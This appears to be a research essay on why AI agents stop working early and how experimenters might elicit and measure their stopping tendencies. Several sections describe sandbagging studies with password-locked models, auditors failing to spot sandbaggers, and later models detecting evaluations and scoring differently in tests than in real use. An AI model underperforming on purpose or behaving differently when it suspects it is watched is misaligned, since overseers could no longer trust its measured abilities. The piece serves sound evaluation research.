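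Wu and colleagues' experiment does show that the model stopped reasoning before it reached the accuracy it was capable of. The model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a short summary, and starts again with only the problem and the summary. After 12 rounds, its accuracy on HMMT 2025, another mathematics competition, had risen from 40 to 57 per cent without new training. Wu and colleagues then trained the model to reason from summaries, still with at most 16,000 tokens per round. Its accuracy reached nearly 70 per cent with 512,000 tokens in total, 32 times the limit for one round.

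The model worked 32 times longer because the scaffold restarted it a set number of times, not because the model chose to continue. Within each round it still stopped at about the usual length, so the method got more work out of the model without changing its stopping habit.

### A habit of length or a sense of enough

A model that regularly stops at about step 30 after training with a cap of 50 may have learned to finish runs at around that length, or it may have learned to stop when the result is good enough, which happened at around step 30 on its training tasks. Either would produce the same behaviour on tasks like those in training, but they would lead to different behaviour on a much longer one.

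Suppose the agent now has to date a bridge from scattered parish records, which takes about 300 steps. If it learned to stop after a certain number of steps, it should stop between steps 30 and 50 and guess, however weak its evidence. If it learned to judge when it has enough evidence, it should keep going for hundreds of steps, until its evidence is about as good as it usually was when it stopped in training. On an easy question, the first kind of agent should keep checking after the answer is clear, while the second should stop after a few steps.

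The cap could be responsible in both cases. If only quick answers earned rewards, the model might have learned to accept an answer that is 50 per cent likely to be right. It would then work on the parish records for much longer than 30 steps and still stop with a poor answer. Showing that a training cap caused early stopping therefore doesn't settle which of the two the model learned.

Limits during training may teach an agent to stop at a habitual length or to recognize when it has done enough, and there is evidence for each. The behavior of the models that Xue and colleagues trained with 256 tokens, and of the one that Setlur and colleagues trained with 4,000, is consistent with a habitual length. Tang and colleagues' agent continued past its training limit on hard questions, which fits better with recognizing when it has done enough. But that agent went to less than twice its training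 limit, and Setlur and colleagues' mathematics models went to two or three times theirs. The only evidence at 8 to 16 times the training length, without a scaffold that restarts the model, comes from Countdown, a simple number puzzle.

A much longer run could also go wrong in a way that neither reading predicts. Wu and colleagues note that models which continue past their training length often become repetitive and wordy. An agent at step 200 might repeat the same searches because the situation is unlike anything in its training. It would have no habit of stopping at step 30, and it would also be unable to tell when it had done enough.

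The long task also has to be a single piece of work. Finding the construction dates of sixty bridges at five steps each takes 300 steps as well, but an agent with a habit of stopping after five steps could finish that job by treating each bridge as a new task. Its total number of steps would grow with the length of the list, just as it would if the agent could judge when it had done enough work.

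## How hard should an experimenter push the agent to continue?

An agent that usually stops at step 30 may still be able to work to step 300. An experimenter can find out by pushing it past its usual stop, but the answer depends on how hard they push. If the push is too weak, an agent that would readily do more looks restrained, which is called under-elicitation. The Qwen3.7-Max run that ended with "Ready for your next instruction" may be an example, since nobody sent the next instruction. Over-elicitation occurs when the experimenter pushes so hard that they create a new behaviour and credit it to the model.

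*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured example of over-elicitation. The researchers used a model called Oak, which their colleagues had trained to do badly on computer-security exercises unless the prompt contained a password. The password raised Oak's score by 13 percentage points, while further training on a single worked example raised it by about 35. The extra 22 or so points were not part of what the trainers had hidden. Either the example taught the model something, or it brought out an ability that the password didn't.

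### Five ways to push

| Push | What the experimenter does | What extra work would show |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chance | Lets the agent choose between continuing and finishing | The agent had no strong tendency to stop there |
| Information | Tells the agent how much budget remains | It had misjudged its budget, or took the number as a hint |
| Instruction | Tells the agent to keep working | It continues when asked |
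| Blocking | Takes away the agent's means of ending the run | It is able to do more |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further | A slightly different model does more |

It is hard to give an agent a neutral chance to continue. When McFadyen and colleagues let agents resubmit their answers, they also suggested in the prompt that the agents refine the answer or try something different, which is close to an instruction to continue.

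Some scaffolds push the agent to continue by default. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave an agent 24 hours for each machine-learning competition. Whenever the agent ended a turn early, the scaffold sent it a short message with the time remaining. This agent reached medal standard more often than versions that the scaffold ran as a series of separate sessions. But the versions also differed in their instructions and tools, so the comparison doesn't show how much the message contributed.

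Telling an agent its budget can lead it to do extra work that achieves nothing. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, doubling the stated budget led agents to answer at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls to a source that kept failing, and succeeded no more often.

Liu and colleagues had the scaffold respond to each answer their search agent proposed by telling it that budget remained and to explore more sources. The scaffold repeated this until the agent had declined to use any tool five times in a row. Accuracy rose and then levelled off, although it kept rising for longer when the agent also had the running budget display. Because the message contained both a fact about the budget and an order, either could have caused the gain.

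Agents can also follow an instruction without doing more work. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) told a model how many reasoning steps to use. When they asked for more steps, it wrote shorter ones, and the total number of tokens stayed about the same. An experimenter who counted only steps would have thought the instruction worked.

### Blocking the end of a run

Muennighoff and colleagues also introduced budget forcing. A reasoning model writes its reasoning, then an end marker, then its answer. Budget forcing prevents the model from writing the marker and adds "Wait" instead, so the model has to continue reasoning. In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three. Budget forcing can also cut reasoning short by inserting the marker early, so the model has to answer with what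 it has.

Muennighoff and colleagues blocked their own model, s1-32B, from stopping. This raised its accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50 to 57 per cent, or from 15 to 17 of the 30 problems. The gains flattened out at six blocks, and blocking stops too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

The added word mattered as well as the extra reasoning. When the model was blocked twice from stopping, with no word added, it solved no more AIME problems, and it got 14 fewer of 500 problems right on an easier mathematics test and 5 fewer of 198 science questions. With "Wait" added, it got one more AIME problem and four more science questions right, and did no worse on the easier test. These differences are small, but they suggest that "Wait", which was meant only to give the model more time, helps partly by hinting that something is wrong.

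Blocking the end of reasoning often makes other models less accurate. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tried it on models distilled from DeepSeek's R1, which are trained to imitate R1's output. Accuracy almost always fell below that of ordinary runs, because the extra tokens often overwrote useful partial work. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested zero, two, four, six and eight blocks. One 7-billion-parameter model coped better than two alternatives with up to six blocks, but its accuracy dipped at eight. One of the alternatives lost accuracy throughout.

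*Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a test on a small Qwen3.5 model trained with a cap of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers removed the model's final answer and the marker, then added "Wait". The model used more tokens but didn't regain the benefit of longer reasoning. If the cap had taught it only to stop early, blocking the stop should have helped. The model also seems to have reasoned in a way that extra tokens didn't improve, though a better prompt than "Wait" might have had more effect.

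With agents, experimenters have usually changed more than the option to end the run. In *PaperBench* (2025), agents had up to 12 hours to replicate a machine-learning paper from scratch. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming that they were done or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The researchers then removed the option to end the run and wrote new prompts that encouraged the agent to work piece by piece.

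| Model | Could end the run | Could not end the run, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The researchers suspect that the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better, which would explain why Claude did worse. Early stops may therefore have hidden less of o1's ability than the almost half that its result alone suggests. In a longer run on a few of the papers, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour, so most of its gain probably came from the prompts or from not quitting very early, and little from the extra hours.

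If the experimenter blocks an agent from stopping, the agent's extra work can show that it was able to do more, but not that it was willing to.

### Models trained to hide an ability

Experimenters usually don't know what an agent could have done with the right push, so they test their methods on models built to have known abilities. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) established this approach, using models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to bring the ability back without the password. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably.

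Later researchers have used such models to study sandbagging, which is deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. They measure how much of the hidden ability a push restores:

recovery = (score after the push − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

A recovery of 100 per cent means the push did as well as the password. For Oak, recovery was 35/13, or about 270 per cent, which suggests over-elicitation. Nobody has a password for an ordinary model, so an experimenter who gets a 35-point gain from one can't tell whether the gain is too large.

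*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) tested eleven locked models on multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning recovered 90 to 103 per cent of the gap on average, while adding random noise to the weights recovered at most 3 per cent. Reference-grafting, which sets part of the model's internal activity to the value it has when the model answers honestly, recovered 94 to 101 per cent.

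They also applied this method gradually. In one model, accuracy stayed at the locked level until the setting was about 60 per cent of the way to the honest value, and then jumped. If prompts work similarly, three weak pushes could all fail on a model that a slightly stronger push would unlock completely. An experimenter should therefore not conclude from the failure of weak pushes that stronger ones would fail too.

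Taylor and colleagues mixed two sandbagging models with three harmless ones and had a separate team work out which were which. Using transcripts, prompts and measurements of internal activity, the team classified only one of the five correctly. Prompting misled them most, because it improved some harmless models more than it improved one of the sandbaggers, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task. The team also found it suspicious that one harmless model kept repeating failed commands, but the model was just weaker than they expected. An experimenter who expects hidden persistence could misread an agent's early stops in the same way.

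Fine-tuning on one worked example brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers, although the team ran out of time to try it on Oak's task during the game. But it also raised one harmless model's score on difficult science questions by 10 points. The team trained for many rounds and kept the one with the best test result, which favoured large gains. Even with fine-tuning, the team classified only two of the five models correctly.

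The kind of push that works also differs between models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to restore the accuracy of models that had been told to answer badly. Putting five worked examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 27 to 73 per cent. The same method lowered Mistral-24B's accuracy from 24 to 16 per cent, while fine-tuning raised it to 68 per cent.

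Fine-tuning isn't always a stronger push than putting examples in the prompt. On two password-locked Mistral models, five examples in the prompt gave 58 and 51 per cent accuracy, while full fine-tuning gave only 28 and 18. Le and colleagues' fine-tuning did far better on their own locked models, so the way the lock and the fine-tuning are done must matter a great deal.

### "Cannot" and "does not"

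A push that gives no help with the task provides the clearest evidence that a model could have done better. When Niyigaba and colleagues added random noise to the weights of Qwen3-32B, its accuracy rose from 27 to 56 per cent on a test where guessing would be expected to score 25 per cent. The noise contained no answers or advice, so the model must already have had the ability.

For early stopping, the closest equivalent is a neutral message such as "You may continue or finish." If the agent resumes after this message and its result improves, it could have continued usefully but stopped anyway. If the result improves only after fine-tuning on long, successful runs, the training may have taught the agent how to use the extra steps. The experimenter then needs a comparison, such as the same training on a model known to have been doing its best.

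A failed attempt to draw out an ability is weaker evidence than a successful one. Le and colleagues also tested a locked model with a second defence, called circuit-breaking, which scrambles the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. No method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19 per cent of the gap, yet with the password the model was still within 4 percentage points of its original accuracy. A careful experimenter who didn't have the password would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task. Niyigaba and colleagues had more success with fine-tuning on another circuit-broken model, so whether fine-tuning fails depends on the details.

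The score can be misleading. On a circuit-broken model from other researchers, Le and colleagues' method seemed to recover 89 per cent of the gap when they looked only at the model's choice of answer. But much of the model's text was incoherent, and counting only coherent answers reduced the figure to 35 per cent. Similarly, an agent that continues for another 50 steps may only be repeating itself.

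All of these models hide answers, whereas a restrained agent stops working. For a closer test, an experimenter could train an agent to stop at about step 30 unless the prompt contains a password, then try each push without the password. The experimenter could then see which pushes can reveal a habit of stopping and which add persistence the agent never had.

### The smallest push that works

There is no correct strength for a push, so it is fairer to measure the weakest push that changes the agent's behaviour. Experimenters should do this both for pushes to continue and for pushes to stop, because an agent that continues when asked might stop just as readily when asked.

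Suppose an experimenter finds a point in a run where about half the copies of an agent end within the next five tool calls. From there, the share that end can rise or fall by the same amount. The experimenter makes many copies at that point and gives each one a push of a certain strength, to continue or to stop. The smallest push to continue is the weakest that lowers the share ending within five calls from 50 to 25 per cent, and the smallest push to stop is the weakest that raises it to 75 per cent. Detecting a change of that size reliably takes about 60 copies per condition.

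Four agents might respond to a plain instruction as follows. The figures are the share of copies that end within five calls.

| Agent | No push | Told to continue | Told to stop | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 90% | Weak default |
| B | 50% | 45% | 55% | Firm tendency |
| C | 50% | 45% | 90% | Resists continuing |
| D | 50% | 10% | 55% | Resists stopping |

An experimenter who only told agents to continue would not be able to tell A from D, or B from C.

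Blocking doesn't belong on this scale because it always prevents the agent from stopping. The experimenter can instead repeat the instruction and count how many times the agent declines, as Liu and colleagues' scaffold did. Each level needs several wordings and an irrelevant message for comparison, since unrelated prompts changed scores in Taylor and colleagues' game. Because the pushes don't have a fixed order of strength, the experimenter should try all of them and report every result, including those from levels above the first one that succeeds.

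The two directions also need different starting points, or an agent that always obeys could seem to have good judgment. In *When May an Agent Stop?*, some runs began with work missing, and each of the 24 tasks also had runs that began with the work complete, so the researchers could count both premature stops and needless continuation. An experimenter could use the same two starting points and vary the push.

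Published results allow only a partial test of the measure. The best test comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours. The agents ended 91 per cent of runs themselves. *OWE-Bench* also ran six models with shorter limits, down to 1/128 of the full time, and the Claude models stopped at about the same share of whatever limit they had. Claude Opus 5.5 used 75 per cent of the full limit on average. At that rate, an agent would stop after six hours if it had eight, and after about 22 minutes if it had half an hour.

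By this measure, the Claude models have only a weak default about how long to work, since they stop later under a longer limit and sooner under a shorter one. But the share of the limit they use is much steadier, so their real tendency may be to use a certain share of the time allowed. The change in hours is also partly good planning, because an agent with half an hour has to finish sooner, and every model scored higher with more time.

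In Ramp's test, GPT-5.4 ignored its budget counter and resisted mild pushes to stop. Ramp had no reason to push the agent to continue, since it was already continuing, so the agent could be like B or like D.

### Obedience as a disposition

One obvious objection to calling agent A's default weak is that developers train models to follow instructions, so a tendency to obey is in the weights as much as any tendency to stop. Agent A might be firmly disposed to stop at this point unless somebody asks it to continue. The smallest push that gets it to continue would then measure its obedience much more than its restraint.

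The objection is right about agent A. "Stops unless asked to continue" is a real disposition, and an experimenter should describe it with that condition included. But agent C stops when told to and mostly ignores the instruction to continue, so something in it favours stopping in particular. General obedience can't explain this, because it should make the agent follow both instructions.

Agent B needs another comparison, because it might ignore instructions of every kind. The experimenter can ask it to change an unrelated habit, for example by writing its notes in French. If it switches at once but still stops at the same point, its stopping point is harder to change than its habits in general. If it ignores that request too, the result reflects a general tendency to ignore instructions.

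The condition also matters for the argument about AI risk, because if telling an agent to "keep working" ends its moderation, any operator can remove that moderation as easily as raising a cap. Agent C would stay moderate under that prompt, although a stronger push or more training might still change that. Agent A has one advantage over B and D in that it stops when told to.

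## Which experiments could separate the explanations?

Agent C resisted when pushed to continue, but that doesn't show why it first stopped. It might have judged its answer good enough, overrated it, or learned a fixed length in training. No single change to the experiment can distinguish all of these explanations, but a series of changes can rule out most of them if the experimenter starts with those that take the fewest resources and copies each run at the moment it stops.

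### A protocol in six stages

Suppose an agent has to date a county's sixty bridges and usually stops after about 40 tool calls, with half of the dates missing.

The experimenter first needs to log one cause of ending for each run, as Joshi proposed, along with the full prompt, every message and a snapshot of the agent's files. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that the record determines which effects anyone can estimate afterwards. If a cap or a scaffold rule ended most runs, there is little restraint to explain yet, and the experimenter should loosen that limit before going on.

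Next, the experimenter varies the enforced cap (100 or 400 calls) separately from the stated budget (100, 400 or none). One of the six combinations would promise the agent 400 calls but cut it off at 100, so it is better left out. When no budget is stated, a neutral sentence of the same length takes its place. If the agent's stopping point changes with the stated budget while the cap stays at 400, the wording is at least part of the cause. If the stopping point changes with neither the stated budget nor the cap, neither explains it, at least between 100 and 400 calls.

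In the third stage, the experimenter copies runs at the point where the agent stops on its own and continues the copies under different conditions. This shows whether the agent could have gained from continuing, and whether it stopped because it misjudged its own result.

In the fourth stage, the experimenter changes the task by raising the stakes, lowering the cost of each call and making progress slower. In the earlier three-agent example, higher stakes affected only the agent that weighs costs, and a slower task affected the satisficer most. Lowering the cost of each call should have the same effect as raising the stakes, because the cost-weighing agent's stopping point depends only on the ratio of stakes to cost. This helps check for demand effects, since an agent that reads "this answer is worth double" as a hint to be thorough has no reason to respond equally to a lower cost per call.

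An agent may also ignore a price. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a correct answer earned 1 point and each call cost 0.05 points. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still answered at the deadline and did no better than when they knew only the budget. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on almost every question, whether or not its search results had been useful. So an agent that doesn't respond to a price may be a satisficer, or it may have ignored the price. Slowing the task is more reliable because the experimenter can do it without changing the prompt, for instance by having the search tool return fewer results.

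Another experiment is to run the same model on the same tasks in a different scaffold, matching the prompt, tools and caps as closely as possible. If the model stops at a very different point, as the number of calls changed when Arjmandi switched scaffolds, the tendency comes from the combination of model and scaffold, and we shouldn't attribute it to the weights alone.

Retraining comes last because it costs the most. The experimenter trains separate versions of one open-weight model with caps of, say, 30, 100 and 300 steps, and tests each version at every cap, as Zhao and colleagues did. The tasks have to need more steps than the short caps allow, and Zhao and colleagues' tasks rarely did. If versions trained with higher caps stop later, the training cap taught the agent something about when to stop.

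Whenever loosening a limit changes where the agent stops, the experimenter should keep that limit loose and repeat the earlier stages, because the tightest limit hides the effects of the others.

### What each explanation predicts

The table treats each explanation as if it acted alone. "Later" and "earlier" refer to the stopping point. "Either" means the direction depends on the new setup, and "no gain" means extra steps don't improve the result. Letters mark pairs of explanations that the protocol can't fully separate.

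| Explanation | Raise hidden cap | Raise stated budget | Invite copies to go on | Tell copies their true score | Raise stakes or cut step cost | Slow the task | Change scaffold | Train with longer cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced cap | later | same | no self-stop to copy | no self-stop to copy | same | same | either | same |
| Scaffold's ending rule | same | same | later, with any message | later, with any message | same | same | either | same |
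| Stated budget | same | later | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Capability ceiling (a) | same | same | no gain | no gain | same | later | either | unclear |
| Weak elicitation (a, b) | same | later | later | later | later | unclear | either | same |
| Habit of a fixed length | same | same | same | same | same | same | same | later |
| Overrates its result | same | same | same | later | same | unclear | same | unclear |
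| Settles for enough (b, c) | same | same | same | same | same | later | same | unclear |
| Weighs costs (c) | same | same | same | same | later | later, then earlier if very slow | same | unclear |

Raising a hidden cap, the most common budget experiment, separates only the first row of the table from the rest. The explanation that the agent settles for enough also predicts only one change, a later stop on slower tasks. To support it, an experimenter needs to find that change and get null results in several other tests, each of which could have detected an effect.

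Experiments cannot separate the capability ceiling from weak elicitation (a), because failed attempts to elicit an ability never prove that it is missing, as Le and colleagues showed with their circuit-broken model.

Weak elicitation and settling for enough (b) can both describe an agent that settles unless someone asks it to continue. In that case, they lead to the same predictions, so no experiment can separate them.

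The last pair (c) is harder to separate. Training may have given an agent an aversion to long runs that no price in the prompt can change. Such an agent weighs the drawbacks of continuing but looks indifferent to stakes. On very slow tasks it stops earlier, with a worse result. A satisficer does the same if its standard falls when good results are hard to find, as Simon expected standards to do. If the standard falls in the right proportion, the two agents behave identically on every task. Records of stopping points could not then distinguish them, though evidence from inside the model might.

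### Copying a run when it stops

A language model's only memory between calls is the text it receives, so an exact copy of that text and the agent's files puts a second agent in the same position as the first. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) defines the state to copy as the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) used the same idea to study search. It reused a logged run up to a list of ten results, deleted one document from the list, and let the agent continue. Everything before the deletion was identical, so later differences came from the deletion or from chance.

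Experiments need a separate comparison to measure the role of chance. *Causal Agent Replay* first redraws the same decision many times without changing anything. If an agent that stopped at call 40 stops again in 95 of 100 redraws, stopping was the likely decision at that point. If it stops in only 30, the original run caught an unusual decision, and anyone explaining why the agent "chose" to stop there would be explaining random variation.

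After that, the experimenter continues other copies from just after the stop, with one short message each:

- a placebo, such as "Your answer has been saved."
- the same sentence followed by "You may continue or finish."
- the same sentence followed by the answer's true score

The placebo matters because any message gives the agent another turn. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that do computer-security tasks, used matched sets of three runs, one with no message, one with a placebo and one with a message aimed at a suspected obstacle. Its main comparison was between the placebo and the targeted message. It also recorded whether each run reached the point where the message was due and whether the message arrived, so that an undelivered message wasn't counted as one that didn't help.

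If 20 per cent of copies do more work after the placebo and 35 per cent after the invitation, the invitation accounts for 15 percentage points. If the true score raises the share to 70 per cent and the answers improve, the agent probably stopped because it overrated its result, though the agent may also take the score as a hint that somebody wants more.

The experimenter also has to decide what happens when the agent stops a second time. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) distinguishes three effects: the effect of a single message when no more follow, the effect of that message when later messages continue at random, and the effect of a complete rule, such as "invite the agent whenever it stops with half its budget left", compared with never sending a message. A single message is best for explaining one stop, while the complete rule is more useful to an operator who wants to know how much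 work the agent would do if someone kept asking.

### A model for starting from fixed checkpoints

The most thorough example of this kind of design comes from October 2026. Lyu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?*, asked what a failed programming agent was missing. They froze 194 short programs that Qwen3-4B had got wrong and 126 failed patches to larger software projects from an agent built on Qwen3-14B. They then copied each failure into eight conditions, one for every combination of three resources:

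- computation, a written analysis of up to 2,048 tokens
- information, a description of what the code had to do
- feedback, a report from running the faulty code on public tests

Every copy ended with one revision, using the same prompt template and output limit. The score was the share of hidden tests that the revised code passed. A resource's value was its average effect on this score across all combinations of the other two resources.

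On the short programs, computation was worth 0.131 to Qwen3-4B, the weakest model, but only 0.007 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Information was worth between 0.064 and 0.136 to all six models, and feedback was worth at most 0.033. So a strong model that gives up on such a program may lose little by not thinking longer, yet still be able to fix the program if someone explains the task better. An experimenter who offered it only a bigger token budget would see little improvement and might report that the model had reached the limit of its ability.

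In the shared set, one of the design's two sets of starting points, every model repairs the same failures, so differences in the results come from the models. But a weak model produced those failures, and they were easy for the strong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 82 per cent of the hidden tests with no help, compared with 34 per cent for Qwen3-4B, so Sonnet had less room to improve. Lyu and colleagues therefore also looked at the 24 programs on which all six models did badly. The two strongest models still gained only about 0.03 from computation on these programs, which was not distinguishable from zero.

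In the other set, each model repairs its own failures. These are the cases that matter for that model, but they differ too much between models to be a good basis for comparison. Lyu and colleagues ran this version only for DeepSeek-V3.2, on 30 failed patches. A full description of the fix produced a gain of 0.079 on those patches and 0.083 on the shared ones, so the choice of starting points made little difference in that case.

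A study of stopping needs both shared cases and cases taken from each model's own runs. The experimenter can compare models by giving each of them the same half-finished bridge search and counting how many stop. Explaining one model's restraint requires starting from the points where that model itself stopped. The shared search also has another weakness, because a model may distrust work it would have done differently and start again.

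Lyu and colleagues' controls carry over more easily. They replaced the real description with irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text lowered scores by only 0.016 for Qwen3-14B and 0.002 for DeepSeek-V3.2, and the real description scored higher than the irrelevant text by 0.195 and 0.126, respectively. They also checked that no hidden test or reference solution had leaked into a prompt, fixed their definitions before looking at any results, and logged later changes.

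They also asked four of the models which resource they wanted. Three requested feedback in at least 95 per cent of cases and, on the short programs, gained less than they would have by choosing at random. An agent that says it stopped because it needed test results may therefore be wrong about what it needed.

Lyu and colleagues deliberately allow only one revision. They explain that in a longer run, feedback would also bring extra attempts and a signal about when to stop, which would make their measurement harder to interpret. An experiment on stopping has to let the copies continue, because it measures how many more steps they take. Fixing the message at the checkpoint and sending nothing afterwards keeps the copies comparable at the start, though they will soon diverge.

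### Testing the method on planted rules

These methods could still give confident wrong answers, and nobody can check those answers on an ordinary model because its true stopping rule is unknown. The methods should therefore first be tested on agents built with known rules. One team builds agents that stop at a quality threshold, after a fixed number of calls, or when the benefit of another call no longer justifies the budget it would use. A second team, which isn't told which agent has which rule, applies the protocol to identify each agent's rule and its setting. If the second team mistakes fixed-length agents for threshold agents, nobody should trust the protocol's results on an unfamiliar model.

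*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* comes closest to separating the explanations. It tested whether agents stop when useless search results pile up. At the same step, it compared the chance of answering in runs where the agent had judged every result useless with the chance in runs where it had judged an earlier one useful. Holding the step fixed avoids a problem with a simpler measure, the chance of answering after four or five failed results in a row minus the chance after one or two, which is that a longer streak of failures also means more time has passed. The study then tried both measures on simulated agents with known rules and a budget of eight actions.

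| Planted rule | Simple measure | Same-step measure |
|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Stops at action 6 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Stops after 3 useless results | +0.39 | +1.00 |
| Stops after 5 useless results | +0.44 | +0.38 |
| Stops after 7 useless results | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The simple measure gave its highest score to an agent that used only the clock to decide when to stop. The same-step measure avoided that mistake. Neither measure could detect a rule to stop after seven useless results, because the budget ran out before the rule could take effect, making that agent indistinguishable from one that never stops. A method can therefore be right about every rule it detects and still miss one outside the range of the experiment.

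On real models, the same-step measure unexpectedly showed that agents called a failing source's results useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but most rarely stopped for that reason. A chart of run lengths would make these agents look admirably persistent. When the scaffold forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, it was right on 114 of 284 questions. Without that intervention, it answered only one of these questions before its budget ran out.

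Experimenters can plant a rule in the code of a simulated agent, or in a real agent's scaffold, prompt or weights. Simulated agents are easy to run, but they test only the statistics. A rule in the scaffold is certain to operate. *GainCtrl* (2026) describes a controller that predicts how much more quality a run can gain and stops the run when that prediction falls to a set threshold. This controller makes a good test because it behaves much like a satisficer, which stops once quality reaches a set standard. If the best possible quality is 1, a controller with a threshold of 0.2 and a satisficer with a standard of 0.8 both stop at 0.8. If the best possible quality is 0.7, the controller stops at 0.5, while the satisficer never reaches its standard. A method that uses only fully solvable tasks can't distinguish the two, so the right verdict would be "undetermined".

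Prompts are a less reliable way to plant a rule. When *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* stated the rule of five useless results in the prompt, only two of the four open models followed it even partly. They scored +0.09 and +0.08 on the same-step measure, compared with +0.37 and +0.33 when the scaffold enforced the rule. The same caution applies to the system prompts that Romero and colleagues suggest for setting a model's propensities.

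Training the rule into an agent's weights comes closest to the restraint we want to detect, but the trainers have to confirm on new tasks that the agent follows it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* used simulated agents that decided when to stop based on clocks, deadlines and counts of useless results. The remaining experiment is to train quality thresholds, fixed lengths and cost rules into real models. If the method failed this test, that would be a good reason to stop using it, but passing would not prove that it works on ordinary models, whose tendencies may mix several rules.

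### How many runs it takes

Return to the copies that do further work 20 per cent of the time after a placebo and 35 per cent after an invitation. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a two-sided test, the experimenter needs the following number of runs in each condition:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

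Here p₁ is 0.20, p₂ is 0.35 and p̄ is their average, 0.275. The two terms in the brackets are 1.238 and 0.523, and the result is about 138.

That figure assumes independent runs. Runs on the same task tend to end alike, because some tasks invite early stopping and others don't. If each task has m runs in a condition and the correlation between them is r, the experimenter has to multiply the total by

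1 + (m − 1) × r

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the experimenter needs 414 runs in each condition, on 83 tasks, if each condition uses its own tasks. Running 138 tasks once each would give the same precision with a third of the runs. With this correlation, even a thousand runs of one task give no more precision than two independent runs.

Copying runs saves much of that cost, because the same stops go into both conditions and differences between tasks partly cancel. If s is the correlation between runs of the same task in different conditions, the factor becomes

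1 + (m − 1) × r − m × s

When s is also 0.5, the invitation has much the same effect on every task, and the factor falls to 0.5. The experiment then needs about 69 copies per condition, taken from 14 stops on different tasks. If the effect varies between tasks and s is only 0.3, the factor is 1.5, and the experiment needs 207 copies per condition from 42 stops. An agent that stops itself early in 40 per cent of its runs would have to attempt about 105 tasks to produce 42 stops. Researchers need to run a pilot to estimate s, because its value isn't known in advance.

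The many "same" entries in the table take more runs to test. With 138 independent runs in each condition and 20 per cent continuing in both, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −9 to +9 points, so an experimenter who finds no difference still can't exclude an effect of 8 points. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 490 runs in each condition. It helps to decide beforehand how small a change would count as none, as *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* did when it set a margin of 5 points for its claims that an intervention did no harm.

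Eight separate tests at the 5 per cent level have about a one in three chance of at least one false alarm, so the experimenter should choose the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. Testing whether an invitation works better at high stakes than at low stakes takes about four times as many runs in total as testing whether it works at all, if the two effects are the same size.

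In a retraining experiment, the sample size is the number of models trained. Testing one model 10,000 times after training it with a 300-step cap measures that model's behavior precisely, but it can't show whether the behavior came from the cap or from chance in that training run. The experimenter needs to train several models at each cap, each with a different random seed.

### Agents that suspect a test

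An agent that thinks it is in an experiment may stop where it thinks the experimenter wants it to. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute's report on how easily monitors can catch misbehaving agents, found that many of the properties that help monitors were weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, in 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

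This doesn't tell us whether suspecting a test makes agents behave better or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, though one might expect the reverse. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the six models in the study mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases and 5 to 23 per cent of real ones, and did between 10 and 37 points worse in the tests.

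A model's guess about the test's purpose mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models that correctly guessed the test was about respecting warnings succeeded 61 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The models made these guesses themselves, so something else about those cases might explain part of the gap.

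In a budget experiment, some copies of an agent might take the setup for a test of thrift and stop earlier, while others take it for a test of thoroughness and stop later, so the average stopping point might not change. After each run, the experimenter can ask the copy what it thinks the researchers were measuring and check whether the stopping point varies with the answer. To find out whether the guess causes the difference, the experimenter also has to assign the guess, for instance by telling randomly chosen copies that the study is about thrift and the rest that it is about thoroughness.

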